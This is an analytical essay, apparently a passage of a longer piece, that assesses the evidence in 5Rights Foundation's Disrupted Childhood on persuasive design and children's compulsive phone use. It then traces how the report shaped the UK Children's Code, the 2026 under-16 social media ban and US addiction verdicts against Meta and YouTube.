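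The weaker claim that early childhood can matter a great deal in later life is reasonable. Dorjee said that children's self-regulation, their ability to manage their thoughts, feelings and behaviour, predicts their later health, earnings and school results. But early childhood can matter in these ways without fixing how a person will use a phone as an adult. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to follow children from before age nine into adulthood and show that their early digital habits persisted even when their circumstances changed.

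### The dispute over addiction

5Rights concedes that "addiction" is a contested term. It raises, but does not settle, the question of whether technology causes excessive use or some people are prone to addictive behaviour anyway. Henrietta Bowden-Jones, the psychiatrist who contributed to the report, writes that young people who cannot control their use are often struggling with low mood, anger, feelings of abandonment or a fear of being left out. In her account, they become more isolated as they drop sports and friends, and then go online more, so distress and heavy use reinforce each other. She thinks that many more young people use their phones too intensely without being addicted, often to cope with growing up.

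Estimates of how many young people are addicted depend heavily on the definition of addiction. 5Rights reports that 42 per cent of young people in one survey said they saw early signs of addiction in themselves. According to the whistleblower Frances Haugen, Meta estimated that 5 to 6 per cent of 14-year-old Instagram users would admit that they had no control over their use and that it harmed them.

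Andrew Przybylski found a much lower figure for gaming. He told a House of Commons committee on 12 February 2019 that his team had followed 5,700 people, and that 0.5 per cent of them met the criteria the American Psychiatric Association had proposed for online games. None of those people still met the criteria six months later. By contrast, he said, half of all smokers who quit are smoking again within a year.

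This is a good reason to doubt that gaming works like nicotine, but 0.5 per cent of 5,700 is only about 28 people. Even if one in ten such cases lasted, a group of 28 would contain no lasting cases about 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05), so the study cannot rule out a small group with a lasting problem. The comparison with smokers is also uneven, because the smokers had tried to stop and the gamers may not have.

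Przybylski sharply criticised much of the other research. He said researchers often take a questionnaire about gambling or smoking, replace those words with the name of a game, and post it on an online forum. He also thought gaming was often a way of coping with trouble at home, which is close to what Bowden-Jones describes.

Przybylski was also sceptical of the companies. Asked whether a company could design an algorithm to get someone addicted, he replied, "Not addicted, but they are targeting specific behaviour." He said that some games got half their revenue from 0.5 per cent of players, and that companies assigned staff to contact these big spenders when they stopped playing. He also warned that the industry would treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that its products were harmless. He called Kidron's 5Rights framework a promising approach to cautious design, but noted that it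 did not draw directly on existing studies.

The case for calling this behaviour addiction would be much stronger if researchers followed children who tried to cut down and found that many kept failing for months or years, even after any depression or family trouble had eased.

### How many children, and how badly

5Rights relies largely on timing to show the size of the harm. Social media spread between 2009 and 2012, and the share of American high school students who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose by 40 per cent between 2009 and 2019. The British figures it cites fit this timing less well. The share of children aged 7 to 16 with a probable mental disorder rose from 12.1 per cent in 2017 to 18 per cent in 2022, well after social media had become common and with a pandemic in between. 5Rights says that for many years people were told not to mistake correlation for causation,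 but most of the evidence it then gives is also correlational.

Disrupted Childhood also cites Facebook's internal research on teenage girls who had suicidal thoughts, in which 6 per cent of those in the United States and 13 per cent in Britain traced the thoughts to Instagram. These figures are alarming, but they cover only girls who had such thoughts, so the shares of all teenage girls must be much smaller. They also depend on the girls' own explanations of what caused the thoughts.

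Iyer told the House of Commons that the average effect matters less than people think. If social media harmed only 20 per cent of America's 40 million teenagers, he said, that would still be 8 million people. He is right that averages can hide serious harm. If 20 children in a group of 100 each lost four points on a wellbeing scale and the other 80 each gained one, the average change would be zero, although a fifth of the group would be much worse off. But most children in that example benefit, so Iyer's argument supports protecting a large minority and does not show that a whole generation is being damaged.

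Several witnesses thought the harm was uneven. De Ionno said it was much greater among less privileged children, and Dorjee said children with ADHD were more vulnerable. 5Rights accepts that some groups are more vulnerable at certain times, which makes it harder to defend its language about a toxic environment for children in general.

Better data could show how uneven the harm is. Przybylski told the House of Commons that, depending on how researchers analyse it, the same data can look terrifying or give officials no clear advice to offer. He wants scientists to publish their hypotheses before they collect data, and to link Britain's long-running surveys of families to the companies' records of what children do. The surveys track children's wellbeing but collect little about their digital lives, while the companies have data on use but little on wellbeing. Linked data would still be observational,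 but it could show which children's wellbeing fell after their use changed, and by how much. To justify 5Rights' strongest language, researchers would have to find sizeable losses across most groups of children, including those who were doing well beforehand, and trials would have to show that design caused those losses.

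## How the report was used to argue for design rules

### What the first edition asked for

The first edition of *Disrupted Childhood* (2018) addressed its 24 recommendations to companies, the government and schools. ITV News listed several that would have changed products directly: a notification blocker, a redesign of endless feeds and an easier way to log off completely. 5Rights also wanted companies to publish information about how they design their services. The PSHE Association mentioned high privacy settings by default and a rule that going offline should be as easy as going online.

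5Rights wanted the government to treat the problem as a public health issue and to define compulsive use as a harm to young people. That definition would have given regulators a reason to act against a feature that kept children online too long, even if everything the children saw was harmless. 5Rights also wanted schools to teach children how persuasive design works and how companies harvest data. It wanted computer science degrees to cover the same topics, which would have reached people who would later build the products.

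Most of these demands assume that children will stay on the services and that the services should change. 5Rights has largely kept to that view, which by 2026 had put it at odds with a government that wanted children under 16 off social media.

### Where 5Rights took it

In July 2019 Poppy Wood, the foundation's head of external engagement, sent *Disrupted Childhood* to the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator. She submitted it as evidence for a market study of online platforms and digital advertising, which pays for much of the attention economy. The letter shows how widely 5Rights tried to apply its argument, but not whether the regulator used it.

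5Rights also gave written evidence to the House of Commons inquiry into immersive and addictive technologies, which questioned Snap about streaks. According to 5Rights Foundation's *DCMS Committee final report on Immersive and Addictive Technology published*, the MPs printed several of its points in their final report. One was that platforms nudge children to stay longer to collect more of their data. Another was that governments had avoided addressing the link between design and compulsion, and the business model behind it. *Disrupted Childhood* makes the same arguments, but the foundation's account does not name it.

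Damian Collins, who chaired the committee, agreed about the business model but proposed different remedies. He wanted games companies to use their data to find vulnerable players, and he wanted effective age checks. Neither measure would require a company to remove streaks or endless feeds.

### The Children's Code

The Children's Code is the British rule closest to what 5Rights wanted, but Parliament required it before *Disrupted Childhood* came out. Kidron led the campaign in the House of Lords to add the requirement to the Data Protection Bill, which became law on 23 May 2018. The report came out on 15 June, so it could influence only what the code contained.

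The new law required the Information Commissioner, the UK's data regulator, to write the standards. The PSHE Association mentions default privacy settings, location tracking and data minimisation (collecting no more data than a service needs). An initial public consultation ran until 19 September 2018, and 5Rights made a submission.

The Commissioner's draft of April 2019 came close to the foundation's main demand. Under its standard on nudge techniques, services should not use them to make children give up unnecessary data, weaken their privacy protections or extend their use. The rule against extending use would have covered much of what *Disrupted Childhood* criticises, but the final code dropped it from the nudge standard. The code took effect in September 2020 and gave companies a year to comply.

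The remaining standard forbids nudges that lead children to hand over unnecessary personal data or turn off privacy protections. A sign-up screen with a large, bright button for sharing a child's location and a small grey one for refusing would break the standard. The code encourages nudges that benefit children, such as steering them towards the more private option or suggesting a break.

The code still addresses extended use in a different standard, which covers using data in ways that are detrimental to children. Under its guidance, services should avoid autoplay that relies on personal data and let children pause without losing their progress. Because this is a data protection code, it can regulate a feature only through the data involved. This works better for a personalised feed, which cannot work without a profile of the child, than for a streak, which needs little more than a count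 of days.

The April 2019 draft is the best sign that the campaign affected the code's content. But the report's influence is hard to separate from Kidron's, because she had fought for the legal duty, chaired the charity that answered the consultation, and was one of the report's three authors. An internal draft that changed after officials had read *Disrupted Childhood* would be better evidence.

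Courts and the Commissioner must take the code into account, but breaking it is not in itself an offence. 5Rights now wants Parliament to put the standards into primary legislation, which would make them binding.

The approach has spread beyond Britain. In 2021 IEEE, an international body of engineers, published IEEE 2089, a voluntary standard that sets out a process for designing age-appropriate services and is based on the 5Rights principles. California passed its own Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, modeled on the British code and co-sponsored by 5Rights. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the Act as a violation of free speech. In March 2025 a federal judge barred the state from enforcing any of it while the case continued, and California appealed.

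### What companies changed

The 2023 edition of *Disrupted Childhood* credits regulation with TikTok's decision to stop sending teenagers push notifications late in the evening. It says YouTube switched autoplay off by default for minors in the same period. The companies announced these changes in August 2021, a few weeks before the deadline for complying with the Children's Code.

The code probably played a part, given the timing and because a company that makes money from users' attention has little commercial reason to send fewer alerts. But it was not the only pressure, since American politicians were also questioning the platforms about children that year, and the changes applied well beyond Britain.

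Steve Wood, a former deputy information commissioner, examined the effects of regulation more systematically in two studies, published in 2024 and 2026 with Digital Futures for Children, a research centre that 5Rights runs jointly with the London School of Economics. *Growing up in the Online World*, 5Rights' response to a government consultation in May 2026, summarises both. In the 2024 study, Wood found that the Children's Code had led to meaningful changes in design, particularly stronger default settings. In the 2026 study, he found that British and European rules still influenced companies, but that companies were relying more on tools that users have to operate themselves. He also found uneven implementation and signs that regulators were losing momentum in some areas.

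Wood used to work for the regulator that wrote the code, and his studies come from a centre that 5Rights co-runs, so his favourable 2024 finding should be treated with some caution. The less favourable 2026 results are easier to trust for the same reason. Neither finding shows that children spent less time online or slept better, since a company can change a default setting without affecting what children do.

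5Rights blames weak enforcement for the slow progress since 2021. It points out that data protection law already covers infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised alerts, and says the Information Commissioner has taken very little action. If that is right, the slow progress is stronger evidence about the regulator than about whether design rules can work.

### The case for redesign

The 2026 consultation asked whether social media should have a minimum age of at least 16. 5Rights opposed this and proposed 13 instead. Children under 13 would have no access to personalised services, meaning those that profile them, target content at them or choose what they see by algorithm. Its response to the consultation cites *Disrupted Childhood* for the claim that companies deliberately design services to hold attention.

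For those aged 13 to 18, 5Rights wants independent assessors to certify services, new features and significant product changes before under-18s can use them. An expert panel would write the criteria, with different standards for younger and older teenagers. 5Rights compares this with toys and medicines, which have to meet safety standards before they reach children.

The response also asks the government to require persuasive features to be off by default for all under-18s, and to ban recommendation algorithms that optimise for commercial engagement when the user is a child. Services would have to offer regular chances to stop, including save functions and time reminders, and disclose which persuasive features they use. These two demands are close to what 5Rights asked for in 2018. Certification and the ban on optimising for engagement go much further than anything in the press accounts of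 the first edition.

Certification would matter most because it shifts the burden of proof to the company. Critics now have to show that a feature does harm, and for most individual features nobody has run a trial that would settle the question. Under certification, the company would have to show that the feature was safe, so a feature without that evidence would stay off the market. This would appeal to people who think the likely harm is serious. But it would also delay harmless or useful changes, and a company would struggle to show that a feature was safe for 14-year-olds without first testing it on some of them.

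5Rights opposes a higher age limit partly because it would not change how a service works. A child who gets past the age check would find the same feeds and alerts, without the protections meant for children. Children who wait until 16 would also find those feeds and alerts when they join. The charity also fears that a ban would look decisive and take attention away from the business model.

Some of this criticism applies equally to 5Rights' own proposal. Children also get around an age limit of 13, and 5Rights relies on "highly effective" age checks to enforce it. If those checks can keep out a 12-year-old, they can presumably keep out a 15-year-old. Its stronger argument is that a ban ending at 16 does nothing for 16- and 17-year-olds.

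5Rights extends its argument to AI chatbots because many of them also collect large amounts of data, profile their users and use design to keep people engaged. It says a company should not escape its duties by calling a product a chatbot or an educational tool. Its main example is MagicSchool AI, a classroom product. In an audit by Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone, the system responded to a child expressing suicidal thoughts with American emergency numbers, and gave British ones only after several more prompts. This was a dangerous failure to give good information, rather than an attempt to hold the child's attention. The audit's finding that the product exposed children to commercial tracking by default is closer to the concerns of *Disrupted Childhood*.

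### The case for an age limit of 16

The best argument for a legal age limit of 16 is that a girl who quits Snapchat by herself loses touch with her friends, while a legal limit takes everyone in her year off it at the same time. She then misses much less by being offline, and her parents are no longer the only ones saying no. The government seems to have something like this in mind when it talks of setting "a new normal".

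An age limit is also simpler to check than a design rule. A regulator can find out fairly easily whether a platform lets 14-year-olds open accounts. To find out whether its algorithm optimises for engagement, the regulator needs access to the company's systems and staff who understand them.

Supporters of a ban can also point to how slowly regulation has worked so far. The Online Safety Act, a separate law that Ofcom enforces, requires platforms to protect children from harmful content. The chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted in *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) that nine months after those duties began, Ofcom had found no significant change in how much of this content children saw. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary who helped to develop the law, replied that new harms may be appearing as fast as regulation deals with old ones. He also thought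 Ofcom could do more with its existing powers. Lorna Woods, a legal scholar who helped to devise the Act's approach, said that enforcement had barely begun.

The evidence on development gives some support for an age limit of 16 rather than 13. Orben and her colleagues found that 14- and 15-year-old boys were sensitive to social media, and a limit of 13 would still allow them on the platforms. However, a correlation is a weak basis for any exact threshold.

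The strongest objection to a ban on social media for under-16s is what children would lose. *Do not ban social media for under 16s*, a UK Parliament petition with 217,682 signatures, calls social media a lifeline for some young people and the way many talk to their friends. The government's plan partly addresses this by leaving messaging services such as WhatsApp open to them, but it does less for children whose support comes from people they know only online. Constantin (2026) reported in *UK under-16 social media ban* that some of the child-safety charities that had campaigned on the issue thought a blanket ban could backfire.

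### The case for leaving it to parents

In the week that *Disrupted Childhood* first appeared, the games analyst Piers Harding-Rolls told an industry conference that parents must take a major part of the responsibility for time spent gaming. According to ITV News, he used Fortnite as an example and said it did not exploit its players, since it had no loot boxes and made its money from cosmetic items. He did not hold parents solely responsible, and he praised the game's maker, Epic Games, for considering its young audience.

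The case for parental control is stronger than he suggested. Children differ a great deal in how they respond to the same app. A parent can see whether a particular child is cheerful after an hour online or exhausted the next morning, while a national rule has to treat all children alike. Parents can also act without waiting for a regulator or requiring anyone to prove their age.

5Rights replies that relying on parents protects some children much better than others, and that a time limit doesn't change the product itself. Fortnite also turned out to be an awkward example, because in December 2022 its developer, Epic, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds after the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had used dark patterns to trick players into buying things.

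Parental control works best when a parent can see the problem and has a setting that fixes it. Better design would put more parents in that position, so the two remedies are less opposed than they seem in the argument about responsibility.

### What the British government decided

On 15 June 2026 the government chose an age limit. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026), it announced that it would follow Australia's model and stop platforms such as Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and Instagram from serving under-16s. It argued that technology companies had failed to protect children despite plenty of chances. It also cited its consultation, in which nine in ten parents supported a ban and two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms.

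The plan includes some limits on design. Under-16s would also lose livestreaming and contact with strangers on other services, including games. Chatbots that act as romantic companions would have a minimum age of 18. But the ban covers a type of service, an approach 5Rights had warned against. Persuasive design is also used outside social media, so a 14-year-old barred from TikTok could still play a game that sells loot boxes.

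A month later the government came closer to the foundation's position on older teenagers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK social media curfew proposed for older teens* that infinite scroll and autoplay would be off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, with a default curfew from midnight to 6am. Teenagers could reverse all these settings, so ABC News' *UK unveils plans for social media curfew for older teens* (2026) described the curfew as voluntary.

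A default that users can reverse can still have a substantial effect, though about half the participants in the Netflix experiment said they would turn autoplay back on. The effect will also depend on how far companies are allowed to encourage users to reverse it. If an app can show a 16-year-old a bright button every evening for restoring her endless feed, she will soon turn it back on. The nudge standard in the Children's Code covers prompts about data and privacy, so the new regulations would need to cover this kind of prompt.

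In the September update to its *Fact sheet* (2026), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport promised that ministers would lay the first regulations before the end of the year and said the changes should take effect in spring 2027. Some adults will have to prove their age, but many will not, for example because they have had an account for more than 16 years or have linked a credit card to it.

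### The American verdicts

In the United States, juries have moved faster than legislators. American law largely protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, so lawyers for injured children have sued over the design of the products instead. Their argument is much like the one in *Disrupted Childhood*, although nothing indicates that they took it from there. If anything, 5Rights has borrowed from them, since its 2026 response cites a BBC report of a trial in which the court heard that the owners of Instagram and YouTube had built "addiction machines".

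On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube responsible for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who celebrated both this verdict and one in New Mexico the day before. The judge refused the companies' request to overturn the Los Angeles verdict on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* put the award at $6 million. Meta has since appealed, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

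The jury decided what had happened to one person, based on evidence about her. It did not have to decide how many other children the same features harm, and its verdict cannot replace the missing research trials. The verdict also does not specify which features a company should remove. Meta and Google could easily afford $6 million and change nothing, but thousands of similar claims are pending, and losing many of them would make the current designs expensive to keep.
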